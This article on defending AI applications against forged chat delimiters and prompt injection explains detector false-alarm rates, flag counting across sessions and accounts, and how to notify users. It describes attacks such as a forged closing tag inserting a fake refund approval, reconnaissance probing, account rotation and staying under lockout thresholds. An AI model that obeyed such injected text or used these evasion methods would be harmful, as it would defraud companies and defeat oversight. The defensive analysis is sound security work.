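Anthropic already runs probes in many of its products. Its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes probes that inspect tool results before the model acts on them. They flag content that looks like an injected instruction, which covers more than role spoofing. A setting called auto mode adds a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, so an attack has to get past one check on incoming data and another on outgoing actions.

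The September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes a harder test. Gray Swan, a security company, trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. Anthropic reported these results with the models' reasoning switched on:

| Model | Successful attempts without probes | Successful attempts with probes | Scenarios broken with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
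| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.87% | 34.09% | 39 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |

The probes stopped about four fifths of the attacks that would have worked on Opus 5, but only about one fifth of those on Sonnet 5. The reason isn't clear. With reasoning switched off, Sonnet 5 was easier to attack, and the probes reduced the success rate only from 40.30% to 37.51%.

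A good detection rate offers limited protection against a persistent attacker. With Opus 5, the attacker eventually succeeded in every scenario, even with the probes on. If each attempt independently had a 2% chance of success, at least one of 200 attempts would succeed about 98% of the time. However, the attacker had trained on the same 40 scenarios, which Anthropic considers much more favourable to an attacker than real conditions, where repeated attempts also make detection more likely.

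These figures describe products more than individual models. Other safety filters rerouted about 64% of Fable 5.1's requests to the older Opus 4.8, and every successful attack in Fable 5.1's row came from an Opus 4.8 response. Because of this rerouting, the September results also aren't directly comparable with those in the July card.

Probes made less difference elsewhere. When Fable 5.1 operated a computer through its screen, two of 2,800 attempts succeeded without the probes and two succeeded with them. In browser tests, 2.64% of attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 with no safeguards and none succeeded in auto mode. Auto mode combines the probes with the action classifier, so the probes may not account for all of the drop.

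All these tables count successful attacks. They don't show how often the probes interrupt a user whose tool results are harmless, which a company would need to know before copying the design.

### Innocent text that contains delimiters

Delimiters also appear in innocent text other than bug reports and pasted chats. Programmers ask coding assistants about the code that builds their prompts, and students follow tutorials that print a full chat template. Model documentation must show the delimiters because developers need them to use the model correctly.

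Coding assistants are especially prone to false alarms because they read whole files. In *Disallowed special token found*, a post on the forum of the coding-tool company Sourcegraph, a user called krzysztop described working on a repository for learning about language models. Its files contained control tokens, and the tool rejected the files with an error that named the marker for opening a turn. krzysztop asked how to get them accepted as context. Someone replied that the rejection was a guardrail against prompt injection, working as designed.

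The error resembles the one that tiktoken raises by default, so it may have started as a tokenizer check. The owner of the files got the same response an attacker would, with no workaround. Someone in the thread suggested replacing the markers with safe words, much as web pages escape special characters. Encoding the markers as ordinary text would have been even better, since krzysztop wanted to study them.

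Each type of detector is likely to handle such files differently. A string matcher flags all of them. A classifier may flag many, judging by Shire and Kim's security prompts, and a judge may recognise a tutorial. A tutorial with a realistic sample conversation might lead the model to treat part of the file as the user's words. An alert from the role probe would then be correct about the model's confusion, even though the tutorial's author had done nothing wrong. Edelman and colleagues don't report testing this, and none of their three sources of clean runs was chosen because it contained innocent delimiters.

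### Why most alerts can be false

At a false positive rate of 1%, the email assistant's false alarms far outnumbered its correct detections. This can still happen at a rate ten times lower. Suppose a service receives one million messages, of which 100 contain a forgery, and its detector has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. The detector flags 90 of the forgeries and about 1,000 of the other 999,900 messages, so only about one in twelve alerts is real.

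In general, if p is the share of messages that contain a forgery, d the true positive rate and f the false positive rate, then

share of alerts that are real = dp ÷ (dp + f(1 − p)).

With p = 0.0001, innocent messages outnumber forgeries by almost 10,000 to one, so the false positive rate matters far more than the true positive rate. Catching all 100 forgeries would only raise the share of real alerts to 9.1%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% instead would raise that share to 47%.

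Stefan Axelsson applied the same calculation to systems that detect break-ins on computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He concluded that such a system is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise intrusions.

The calculation also shows why a high F1 score can mislead. In Shire and Kim's ordinary test, 53% of the prompts were attacks, so even a poor detector's alerts would have been mostly correct. Their best classifier, with a false positive rate of 1.24%, would flag about 12,400 legitimate messages in the million. Even if it caught all 100 forgeries, fewer than 1% of its alerts would be real.

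The role probes look much better, but the test was too small to show that their false positive rate is very low. They raised no false alarms in 2,156 clean runs. When a detector raises none in n independent clean runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on its false positive rate is about 3 ÷ n. Here that is 0.14%, or about 1,400 false alarms per million innocent messages. The true rate may be far lower. To show with the same confidence that a detector's rate is below 0.01%, a company would need to test about 30,000 innocent messages without a false alarm, and those messages should come from its own traffic.

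An application's false positive rate should be measured on messages from its own traffic because the rate depends on who is writing. For a string matcher, it is the share of innocent messages that contain a string on the list. The table changes only that share, using values invented for illustration, and keeps the million messages, the 100 forgeries and the 90% true positive rate.

| Who receives the messages | Innocent messages with a listed string | False alarms | Alerts that are real |
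|---|---|---|---|
| Florist | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 90% |
| General support desk | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| Company that sells AI software | 1 in 200 | 5,000 | 1.8% |

The same program is therefore a good alarm for the florist and a poor one for the software company.

A second check can remove many of the false alarms. The company could send only the 1,090 flagged messages to a judge, which would cost far less than judging all one million. If the judge confirmed 90% of the real forgeries and 5% of the innocent messages, 81 real alerts and 50 false ones would remain, so 62% would be real.

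That 5% is probably optimistic, because the judge receives only messages that already look like attacks, and detectors make many more mistakes on those. Shire and Kim's best classifier flagged 31.4% of the security prompts from public sources, about 25 times its rate on ordinary prompts. If the judge did equally badly, about 310 false alarms would remain, and only about a fifth of the alerts would be real. The second check works best when it uses information the first did not, such as the model's activations, the message's source or earlier flags from the same sender.

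## Recognising probing across many requests

An email that contains one misspelled closing tag and no instruction could easily be a typing mistake. If the same address sends forty such emails in an afternoon, each with a different spelling, somebody is almost certainly testing the assistant. A detector that examines each email separately may score the fortieth no higher than the first. To find the pattern, the application has to store earlier messages and link those from the same source.

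### Why each request looks harmless

A prober can vary the spelling of a delimiter, or ask the assistant to repeat the text just before their message, since the answer may include the developer's tags. They can also send messages with nothing suspicious in them and watch how the application reacts.

GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* describes an extreme case. The security company runs decoy servers that look like exposed language models. In the eleven days from 28 December 2025, they received 80,469 sessions from two IP addresses. The senders wrote "hi" 32,716 times and asked 27,778 times how many states there are in the United States. No sensible filter would block either message, and GreyNoise thinks the senders chose them to find out which model was answering without setting off an alarm.

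Zenity Labs' *Scanning for AI* reports that its decoys received similar traffic between February and June 2026. The scanners usually checked whether a server was responding, then tried to identify the model, then tested what it could do. They were looking for unprotected servers, not delimiters, but knowing the model also helps an attacker forge delimiters, because the control tokens of open-weight models are public.

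Akamai, which sells a firewall for AI applications, put simple questions to assistants on more than 170 public websites. It got useful answers to 85% of its prompts about what the assistants could do and 40% of those about what they were not allowed to do. A customer might reasonably want to know many of these answers, so the percentages are less alarming than they seem. Akamai argues more convincingly that an attacker can combine the answers to plan an attack.

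*From Recon to Free Flights* (Amit, 2026) describes a multi-step attack on a fictional AI travel agent. The attacker studies the wording of refusals and learns that the agent books a flight only if the conversation contains a successful payment. The attacker then learns what a payment record looks like and inserts a counterfeit one into the conversation. Because only the last step involves a forgery, a monitor that follows the whole session has more chances to stop the attack than a forgery detector, which has one.

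### Signals from a session, an account or a network

The simplest signal is the number of flags from one source. It is more useful when read together with the total number of messages from that source, since a customer who writes every day has more chances to set off a false alarm.

Similarity between messages can also indicate probing. In *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest computing the edit distance between prompts in a session, which is the number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one prompt into another. A run of small distances suggests that someone is adjusting an input and trying again. They also suggest looking for sources that repeatedly come close to a usage limit without exceeding it. This is a position paper, so it gives no detection rates.

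People often resend emails with small corrections, so a small edit distance between two emails isn't enough to identify probing. To check for delimiter probing specifically, the application could remove anything that looks like a delimiter from each email and compare the rest. Ten emails that differ only in the spelling of a tag are unlikely to have an innocent explanation.

The variety of delimiters across requests may also help identify probing. A developer who builds on one model will mostly quote that model's format, but an attacker who doesn't know which model the application uses has a reason to try several formats. Someone writing a guide to chat templates would also use several, so variety is weak evidence without the other signals.

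The sender's response to a refusal may be more revealing. Someone whose bug report is refused will probably remove the tag, describe it in words or ask what went wrong, while a prober is more likely to keep the request and change the tag.

Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, built a detector around similarity. It looks for people trying to extract the system prompt, which would often reveal the delimiters too. A classifier checks each message separately, and the session then goes through three further steps:

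1. The detector represents each message as a list of numbers that captures its meaning, and links it to the most similar earlier message if the two are close enough.
2. It adds up the similarities within each group of linked messages and picks out any group whose total is unusually high.
3. A small neural network examines the pattern of links in that group and decides whether it looks like an attack.

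The third step is necessary because people who edit an essay or debug a program also send long runs of similar messages. A total doesn't show whether the messages form a chain, in which each revises the one before, or a star, in which all are variations on the same original. Neither shape proves an attack, but the network can learn which patterns are more common in attacks.

In tests with one attack message for every nine innocent ones, the detector caught 91% to 100% of the attack messages and flagged at most 3.4% of the innocent ones. The session analysis starts only when a group has 30 messages, so it is much better suited to detecting automated attacks than a patient person who sends ten emails. The false positive rate was below 1% in most tests, but 3.4% would be far too high for blocking accounts when attackers are rare.

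How requests are grouped by source matters as much as which signal is counted. One of the scanners in Zenity's data sent about 23,000 requests while switching between 40 API keys, the codes that identify a customer's software. Counting by key would have spread the evidence over 40 apparent customers, but all the requests came from one network address. Counting by address can have the opposite problem of combining different people's requests, since everyone in an office may share one address.

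A company could also give the whole history to a judge model and ask whether it contains an attack, but this shouldn't replace checks on single sessions. In *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026), a judge that read one session at a time caught 14 of 26 attacks, and a judge that read all the sessions together caught 13. The second judge caught five attacks that the first missed, but it missed six that the first caught, because innocent material diluted the evidence. Together, they caught 19.

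### How much a second flag proves

Suppose one account in 10,000 is hostile and each account sends one message. As in the earlier example, the detector flags 90% of hostile messages and 0.1% of innocent ones. If it flags an account's message, there is an 8.3% chance that the account is hostile.

The same account now sends another message, and the detector flags that one too. If the flags are independent, each one multiplies the odds that the account is hostile by 0.9 ÷ 0.001 = 900:

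odds after n flags = (1 ÷ 9,999) × 900ⁿ.

One flag gives odds of 0.09 to 1, a probability of 8.3%, and two give odds of about 81 to 1, or 98.8%. On these assumptions, the company should hardly react to one flag but could act fairly confidently on two.

The calculation applies only to two flags in two messages. An innocent account that sends 100 messages has about a 0.46% chance of at least two false alarms. Among 9,999 such accounts, about 46 would reach two flags. Even if the one hostile account always does too, only about 2% of the accounts with two or more flags would be hostile. A rule that counts flags therefore needs a time window or an adjustment for message volume.

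Assuming independence is the bigger problem, because a developer who writes about chat templates all day will set off the detector repeatedly for the same reason. Under independence, an innocent account flagged once would be no more likely than any other to be flagged again. The table keeps the 8.3% after one flag and changes only the chance that an innocent account is flagged again on its next message.

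| Chance that the innocent account is flagged again | Chance that an account with two flags is hostile |
|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent) | 98.8% |
| 1% | 89.0% |
| 10% | 44.8% |
| 50% | 13.9% |
| 90% | 8.3% |

The last row applies if all the false alarms come from one in every 900 innocent accounts, and the detector flags 90% of the messages from those accounts. The average false positive rate would still be 0.1%. But the developers behind these accounts would set off the detector exactly as often as attackers do, so flags after the first would provide no further evidence that an account belongs to an attacker.

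A company can estimate the figure in the left column by having someone check a sample of its accounts with one false alarm and count how many had another. If the figure is high, more flags of the same kind won't help much, and the company needs evidence that the developer's habits don't explain, such as an instruction placed after the delimiter or delimiter spellings that change after each refusal.

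The account's history also helps distinguish probing from ordinary use. A pasted template is normal from a customer who has sent one every week for a year, but unusual from a florist's account that has never sent one. An attacker can, however, deliberately build up a history that makes templates look normal.

### Blocking after several flags

If the application closes a session after a set number of flags, it will stop some attackers and lock out some innocent users. Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025), in *Gandalf the Red*, provide a way to compare the two effects. Their model, D-SEC (Dynamic Security Utility Threat Model), treats attackers and users as separate populations. Each population has its own distribution of sessions, and a session is a series of messages in which the sender can learn from each response. The developer tries to maximise

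V = (1 − λ)Q + λR.

Q is the share of attackers who never succeed, and R is the share of users who complete a session without being blocked. The developer chooses λ, the weight, from 0 to 1, given to users' convenience. The best defence blocks everything when λ = 0 and nothing when λ = 1.

The attack data came from Gandalf, an online game in which players try to make a chatbot reveal a password. During October and early November 2024, a special version running on three older OpenAI models collected 279,675 prompts from 15,448 players. The strongest defence combined a search for forbidden words, a second model that checked the conversation, and a strict system prompt. Very few players beat it, and those who beat it on GPT-4 in the open-ended version of the game needed 86.6 prompts on average.

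A session limit relies on failed attempts like these. The researchers took winning sessions in which none of the separate defences blocked the final prompt, ran all the prompts from those sessions through the defences, and counted the flags. A limit of three flags with the combined defence would have stopped 75% of these attacks, because the players' earlier attempts looked suspicious even though the winning prompts looked innocent.

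This result probably overstates how well the method works. The players didn't know that flags would count against them, so they had no reason to be careful. A real attacker could also start again with a new account. The analysis left out the version of the game in which the model summarises text, the one most like the email assistant, because the researchers couldn't reliably identify refusals there.

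The cost to users depends heavily on what they write about. Pfister and colleagues used 1,000 ordinary chatbot prompts and 60 borderline ones that they wrote to trigger the defences, such as a request to convert a word to base64. On GPT-4, the combined defence wrongly flagged 1.9% of the ordinary prompts and 26.3% of the borderline ones. They assumed that flags on innocent messages were independent, so for a session of L messages, a false positive rate p and a limit of T flags,

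chance of completing the session = Σ C(L, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ᴸ⁻ᵏ, for k from 0 to T − 1,

where C(L, k) is the number of ways to choose k messages out of L. With ten messages and a limit of three flags, the application would close about 0.07% of sessions made up of ordinary prompts and 51% of those made up of borderline ones.

Here too, assuming independence may make the rule look safer for ordinary users than it is. Suppose one user in 50 wrote only messages that the defence flags, and nobody else wrote any. The average false positive rate would be 2%, almost the same as before, but the limit would close 2% of sessions instead of 0.07%, and it would lock out the same users every time.

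For the borderline prompts and λ = 0.4, Pfister and colleagues found that the best limit was two flags. With that λ, stopping another 1% of attackers is worth as much as sparing another 1.5% of users. Because Q and R are both percentages, this trade-off does not depend on how many attackers and users there are. If 100 of a million sessions are hostile, it means accepting about 15,000 interrupted innocent sessions to stop one attacker. That might be reasonable for an assistant that can send large payments, but not for one that only displays summaries. A company should work out what its λ implies in actual sessions before it chooses a limit.

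### AppSensor

Web developers faced much the same problem long before chatbots. OWASP, a software security non-profit, started the AppSensor project to detect people looking for weaknesses in a web application. OWASP compares them to someone who walks into a bank and tries random doors. Staff would soon remove that person, but most websites let visitors keep trying.

Coates (2008), in *OWASP AppSensor*, divides events into two classes. A suspicious event could be a user's mistake, such as a stray quotation mark at the end of a username. An attack event is one that a mistake is very unlikely to cause, such as a well-formed SQL injection. Three suspicious events count as one security event, and so does a single attack event. The application adds up the events from all its parts over a rolling 24 hours and responds as follows:

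| Security events in 24 hours | Response |
|---|---|
| 2 | Warning message |
| 3 | Warning and logout |
| 5 | Warning and a 5-minute lockout |
| 7 | Warning and a 30-minute lockout |
| 10 | Indefinite lockout and a message to the administrator |

Coates offers these numbers as a starting point for developers to adjust. The two classes fit delimiters well. A stray closing email tag would be a suspicious event. An old random marker followed by a new instruction would be an attack event, at least if the marker had never appeared in a reply to that sender. An innocent customer could then send five emails with stray tags in a day without receiving a warning.

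An attacker can stay under a fixed daily limit on suspicious events every day. The limit also makes no allowance for users with unusual jobs. Coates noted in 2008 that SQL injection strings have little reason to appear in requests unless the site has a message board for discussing SQL injection. A developer who writes about chat templates likewise has a legitimate reason to send prompt delimiters. Thirty harmless examples in a day would lock that developer's account indefinitely, because each one counts as new evidence.

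### Attempts spread over many accounts

Coates also warned that if anyone can open an account, an attacker can use one until the application locks it, then open another. Newer systems have the same weakness. Nayan and colleagues do not cover attackers who work from several accounts. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) combines evidence from all of a user's sessions but assumes that the attacker keeps to one user ID.

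*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) points out that each extra account an attacker uses may need its own payment or verification method, and that opening and rotating accounts can itself look unusual. Many companies accept email from any address, however, so attackers who plant forged delimiters in emails may face almost none of these obstacles.

A company can look for groups of accounts that behave alike. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, tested this on a different kind of abuse, in which many accounts collect a model's answers to train a copy. Khilar added 50 simulated attackers to real chat traffic and gave each a normal number of messages. Monitors that examined accounts separately caught almost none of the campaigns. A monitor that looked for groups of accounts that shared unusual topics caught simple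 campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%.

Those attackers made up at least 14% of the accounts in each test, far more than most companies would face. When the share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that both caught the campaigns and kept false alarms under control. Campaigns that grew slowly during the weeks used to set the alarm threshold were also much harder to detect, because the monitor had learned to treat them as normal.

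Innocent users also act alike. Students with the same homework ask the same questions, and a company's software sends the same template from several accounts. When small groups of simulated innocent accounts ran a standard mathematics test, they set off one of Khilar's monitors in about 80% of weeks. A popular tutorial could cause similar false alarms in delimiter monitoring by leading hundreds of unconnected people to paste the same chat template in one week. Their flags would not be independent, even though each account had only one.

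Group monitoring is more promising when the company has already identified some of a campaign's accounts. Given 30% of the accounts, Khilar's method identified 96% to 100% of the full set, though it used thresholds and a campaign size that a real defender would not know. A shared payment card or network address could reveal the first few accounts.

### Forgeries planted in documents

Counting flags by account can penalise the person who receives a forgery by email instead of the person who sent it. The support worker who handles the most complaints will open the most hostile emails and collect the most flags. If three flags lock an account, a customer could lock that worker out of the assistant by sending three emails with forged tags, even if none of the forgeries worked.

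The application should count these flags against the source of the text, such as the email's sender, the website or the person who uploaded the file. Zhang and colleagues recommend recording each retrieved document's identifier and origin, and a hash of the passage the model received. A hash is a short code computed from the text, so identical passages have identical hashes. These records can show that one document keeps appearing before something goes wrong, or that a trusted page has suddenly changed.

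Hashes also prevent double counting. If 50 support workers open the same email, the detector raises 50 flags on 50 accounts, which could look like a coordinated attack by the staff. Grouping the flags by hash shows there was only one forgery. An attacker can change a few characters to get a new hash, so the application should also group nearly identical passages.

The sender of a planted forgery may not see the assistant's response, so there may be no sequence of refusals and corrections to find. These methods rely on counting repeated attempts, so they can't detect a forger who sends one well-prepared email.

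## What to do with the text and what to tell the sender

Once a detector flags an email, the application has to decide what to do with the text, what to tell the sender, and whether to keep a record. These decisions are independent, so an application can turn a forged closing tag into harmless text, answer as if nothing had happened, and still store a full record. Developers often settle all three with a single setting called "block". The coding tool that rejected krzysztop's tutorial files, for example, withheld the files from the model and gave their owner an error. Since the sender never sees the record, stopping attackers conflicts with serving honest users mostly in the decisions about the text and the reply.

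### Ways to handle the text

Passing a delimiter on as ordinary text changes the message least. A content encoder does this for control tokens, and escaping does it for the developer's own tags. Anthropic's developer guide, *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections*, recommends putting emails inside a JSON object so that an attacker can't close a tag and break out. This protects a program that parses the JSON, but JSON escapes quotation marks and not angle brackets, so a forged closing email tag would reach the model unchanged. Choi's team also found that forgeries could work on models even when their quotation marks had been escaped.

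An application can also pass the text to the model with a warning. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that when a probe flags a tool result, the application adds a note telling the agent to treat the content as suspect and keep to what the user asked for. A false alarm does little harm because the agent still has the whole text.

The tests of stripping showed that removing delimiters damages some legitimate messages. It can also damage files that an agent edits. Suppose a coding agent opens a tutorial on chat templates, and the application has stripped the delimiters from the agent's copy. If the agent fixes a typo and saves the whole file, it deletes the delimiters from the original too.

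An error stops the request before the model receives it, while a refusal is a reply that declines to help. A person who gets either one has to work out what went wrong, but an agent can often try something else. When auto mode blocks a tool call, it returns the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the false positive rate was 0.4%. If errors are independent, a task with 100 tool calls has about a one in three chance of at least one false block. Ending the session each time would be very frustrating for users. Instead, the agent usually finds another way, and auto mode stops to ask a human only after three denials in a row or 20 in total.

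Refusing also gives attackers a way to switch the application off. Someone could stop a shop's review summaries from working by posting a review that contains a forged tag. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), which proposes a defence against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to produce content it should refuse), acknowledges that suppressing many responses can amount to a denial-of-service attack.

Google limits this problem in Gemini by leaving out only the flagged item. If a user asks for a summary of several emails and one contains a malicious prompt, Gemini summarizes the others. If every email is suspicious, it blocks the whole response. However, Google warns in its help page for ordinary users that Gemini may not respond at all if even one email is malicious.

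The table compares the five main options. A warning can accompany any of the other four, so its effects depend partly on what else the application does.

| Response | What an attacker learns | What an honest sender loses | Does the application still work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the delimiter on as ordinary text | Whether the attack worked | Nothing | Yes, but the text may still fool the model |
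| Remove the delimiter | Whether the attack worked, and perhaps that some text is missing | The deleted characters, and sometimes the point of the message | Usually, except when the task concerns the deleted text |
| Return an error | That a check exists, and possibly which string set it off | The answer, until they find and remove the string | Not for that message |
| Refuse | That the application objects to the request | The answer | Not for that message |
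| Warn the sender | That the application noticed something | Some goodwill, if the warning is mistaken | Yes, if the answer still arrives |

### What silence hides from an attacker

An attacker who learns that an attempt failed can change it and try again. Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak*, argue that plain refusals help automated attacks in this way, because the attacking program uses each refusal to improve a weak first attempt. Their system, ProAct, replaces refusals with fake successes:

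1. A monitor waits for the model to refuse a request.
2. Another model writes a harmless reply that resembles the forbidden content. Many of these replies are meaningless text in a code such as Base64 or Morse.
3. A separate judge checks whether the reply looks like a successful jailbreak, and sends it back for revision if it doesn't.

With ProAct, the attacking program wrongly counts the reply as a success and stops. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, ProAct cut the success rate of a multi-turn attack from 100% to 9% against GPT-OSS-20B, but only from 100% to 52% against Qwen2.5-7B.

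These results support silence less than they seem to, because ProAct lies to the sender instead of staying silent. Zhao and colleagues point out that it acts only when the model refuses a request, but models also refuse some innocent requests, and those users would receive gibberish. A person might also notice that a reply is meaningless when an automated judge doesn't. For the email assistant, faking success would mean telling a forger that the refund had gone through, which is the statement the forger wanted from the company.

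Ordinary silence hides much less, because an automatic reply shows whether the attack worked. If it failed, the sender still can't tell whether the filter caught the tag, the model ignored it, or a payment check stopped the refund.

The more detail a notice gives, the fewer emails an attacker needs to find a gap in the filter. Suppose an attacker has 32 spellings of a closing tag, and the filter misses one of them. If each response shows only whether the filter flagged the email, the attacker has to test the spellings separately, which takes about 16 emails on average. Nearly all of them would be flagged, giving a monitor that counts attempts many chances to detect the attacker. A notice that listed every matched string would reveal the missing spelling after a single email containing all 32. With no notice, the attacker would have to judge each spelling by whether the attack worked. Even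 a good forgery sometimes fails, so each spelling might need several attempts.

*Persona Guardrail* (2026) tested how much such knowledge helps by giving automated attackers different amounts of information about a guardrail that allows only certain kinds of request. The attackers received its general design, the exact model and prompt structure, or the word-for-word list of what it allows. The list helped them most, while knowing the exact model gave no further advantage to attackers who already knew that a guardrail existed. This suggests that the exact rules are the most important thing to keep secret. However, the attacking models refused to write between 17% and 71% of the opening attacks, so a more willing attacker might have made better use of the same information. The comparison also doesn't show how much an attacker gains from learning that a guardrail exists.

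### What silence costs everyone else

Honest senders can't correct a problem that the application doesn't tell them about. For example, if a filter removes every line starting with "User:", a customer who pastes in an old chat might get an answer that ignores half of it. The customer will probably rephrase the question and send the same transcript again.

The company may not notice either. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), which presents several detection techniques, warns that false alarms on tool results make an agent less useful in a way that operators find hard to detect. A summary that omits an innocent paragraph may never lead to a complaint, whereas a successful attack may eventually lead to one about a missing payment.

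A notice can help without describing the filter. OpenAI's Model Spec covers cases where local law requires one of the company's models to leave something out. Each response must then identify the type of information removed and the reason, without revealing the content. That rule doesn't cover security filters, but the same format would suit them. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes a similar practice in Gmail, where Gemini replaces an unsafe web address in a summary with the words "suspicious link removed", so the reader can see what kind of thing is missing and where it was.

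The best argument against notifying the sender is that the application often doesn't need to change anything. If a delimiter reaches the model as ordinary characters and the sender gets a normal answer, the sender has lost nothing and a notice would only confuse them. But if the application deletes text or declines to answer, an honest user has a problem to solve, and a short, general notice seems well justified, even though it gives an attacker a little information.

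A warning might also discourage people from trying again. This seems plausible for a curious customer who could lose their account, but much less so for someone who can create a new email address in a minute. An automated attack would use the warning as feedback. A warning can also come too early. In the earlier example, one that accused an account's owner of an attack after a single flag would be wrong about eleven times out of twelve.

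Anthropic recommends that developers wait until a user has triggered the same kind of refusal several times before telling them that they are violating the usage policy. Developers can then consider limiting or banning the account. Before that point, a neutral message about formatting would help an honest user just as much without accusing them of anything.

### The warnings about o1's reasoning

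OpenAI ran into problems with warning users in September 2024, after it released o1-preview and o1-mini. ChatGPT showed only a filtered version of these models' reasoning, and some users who asked about the hidden part received a warning email. PC Gamer's *'Please halt this activity'* reports that the email told them to stop and said they could lose access to the model for further violations. Landymore's *OpenAI Threatening to Ban Users for Asking Strawberry About Its Reasoning* adds that OpenAI had flagged their requests for "attempting to circumvent safeguards".

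These users asked about hidden text but did not forge any delimiters. The comparison is still useful because users who probe boundaries may also ask about parts of the conversation that the company wants to keep private.

Some users blamed the phrase "reasoning trace" for the warnings, while others thought the word "reasoning" was enough. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, received a warning after telling the model *not* to reveal anything about its reasoning trace. PC Gamer treats this as fairly concrete evidence that OpenAI had banned certain phrases regardless of context. A list of banned phrases would explain his warning, but so would a classifier that handles "not" badly. The reports mostly came from social media, so they can't show how many people received warnings or what share of them had done nothing wrong.

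As users described them, the warnings had disadvantages of both silence and disclosure. They didn't identify the offending words, so honest users couldn't easily avoid those words. But users compared their experiences in public and soon had a plausible guess at the trigger. A vague notice may not hide a simple rule for long when many people can test it. Landymore also thought that OpenAI's secrecy about the reasoning created a problem for red-teamers, who attack models to make them safer.

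OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* describes a warning as a notice and not an immediate suspension, although continued violations may lead to restrictions or permanent deactivation. Users who think OpenAI made a mistake can appeal through a link in the warning email and explain the context.

OpenAI's reasons for warning a user include circumventing safety filters, exploiting vulnerabilities to produce disallowed content, and abnormal patterns of use. A script that tries hundreds of delimiter spellings might count as abnormal use, but pasting in a chat template doesn't obviously fit any of these reasons. The appeal process should help users who receive a mistaken warning, but OpenAI does not promise to identify the message that caused it, so they may have to guess which message to explain.

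### When the forgery is in a document

In an indirect attack, the application can tell the user about the forgery without giving the attacker feedback, at least if the attacker can't see the user's screen. The main developers give different advice on whether to tell the user.

In its sample system prompt, Anthropic instructs Claude to treat instructions inside retrieved content as information to report, and to tell the user briefly that they were there. If a separate screening model detects the attempt first, the developer should replace the raw content with an error or a stripped summary, and consider telling the user.

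OpenAI's advice depends more on the situation. In its description of the ranking of roles, OpenAI says that models should ignore malicious instructions in tool outputs. The Model Spec, in its October 2025 version, gives the assistant four ways to handle instructions from tools:

- ignore those that are clearly unrelated to the task
- follow those that the user clearly intended and that carry little risk
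- ask about those that the user may have intended but that could have serious side effects
- otherwise, make a best guess and "loudly call out" the uncertainty in the answer

In one of OpenAI's examples, a web page contains an instruction for visiting language models to add a "Read more" link to their response. The assistant should leave the link out, and OpenAI doesn't ask it to mention the attempt. In another, a user asks the assistant to follow the security instructions on a company's internal wiki, but someone has altered the page to include instructions to disable two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrative access. Here, though, the assistant should describe the suspicious instructions and ask before doing anything. The user had told it to follow that page, so silently ignoring part of it would leave the job unfinished and the wiki compromised.

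OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list further updates to the Model Spec in December 2025 and August 2026. Neither entry mentions a change to the rules on untrusted text.

For a forged delimiter, Anthropic's approach seems better than silently ignoring it. A web page may contain a stray instruction to language models for many reasons, but a closing tag followed by a false refund approval is evidence of attempted fraud. The support worker needs that evidence to decide how to treat the rest of the email.

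Google tells users whenever Gemini finds a threat. The notice is "Some content was excluded for security reasons" if only some of the emails or documents are suspicious, and "A security risk was identified and blocked" if all of them are. Google explains that users who know about a blocked attack can watch for similar ones, and it links the notice to a help page. The short notices alone don't help much with this, because a user told that "some content" was excluded doesn't know which of ten emails to distrust. Vagueness makes sense when the user may be the attacker, but much less sense when the threat came from someone else's email.

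People can start to ignore notices they see often. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission requests, and Willison agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe. A notice beside a summary doesn't need a click, but staff can still learn to skip it. Almost all notices from the email assistant's original detector would be false. The application should therefore require stronger evidence to show a notice than to encode a tag as text. For example, it could show one only when a judge model confirms that the email also contains an instruction.

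The notice should also come from the application, not from the model that wrote the summary. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which an attack sometimes had to be concealed to count as successful. In one example, the assistant had to follow an instruction hidden in a file without showing any sign of suspicion. A model that has accepted the forged text as genuine will not warn the user about it. If the application displays the notice in its own part of the screen, the email cannot suppress it or convincingly imitate it inside the summary.

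### The refund email

For the refund email, the application should give the model the customer's full text, including the forged tag as ordinary characters. It should deliver the email as a tool result, as Anthropic recommends for all third-party content, because Anthropic trains Claude to be sceptical of instructions in tool results. Deleting the tag would be worse, because the false sentence about a refund would stay in the email and the worker would lose the clearest sign that somebody had tampered with it.

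The support worker should see a notice next to the summary, such as "This email contains text that imitates the assistant's formatting. Check any refund against the order record." A link to the original email would let the worker judge it for themselves. Refusing to summarise the email would also be safe, but the worker would have to read it without help, and a customer could disable the assistant for a long thread by adding one tag.

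The company should not send the customer an automatic message about the tag. A warning would confirm that the company checks for forgeries, and it might go to the wrong person, because senders can put somebody else's address on an email. The worker can still ask the customer about the supposed approval in an ordinary reply.

The same approach works for the other two emails with closing tags. The person testing different spellings doesn't learn whether any of them matched. The web developer's complaint reaches the worker with the stray tag still visible, so the company can fix the leak and thank the customer. At worst, the worker reads an unnecessary notice.

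If a support worker types the tag into the assistant's text box, the application can treat it as plain text and answer normally. If the application has to remove the tag, it should tell the worker: "Part of your message looked like formatting code, so the assistant did not use it." The worker can then describe the tag in words.

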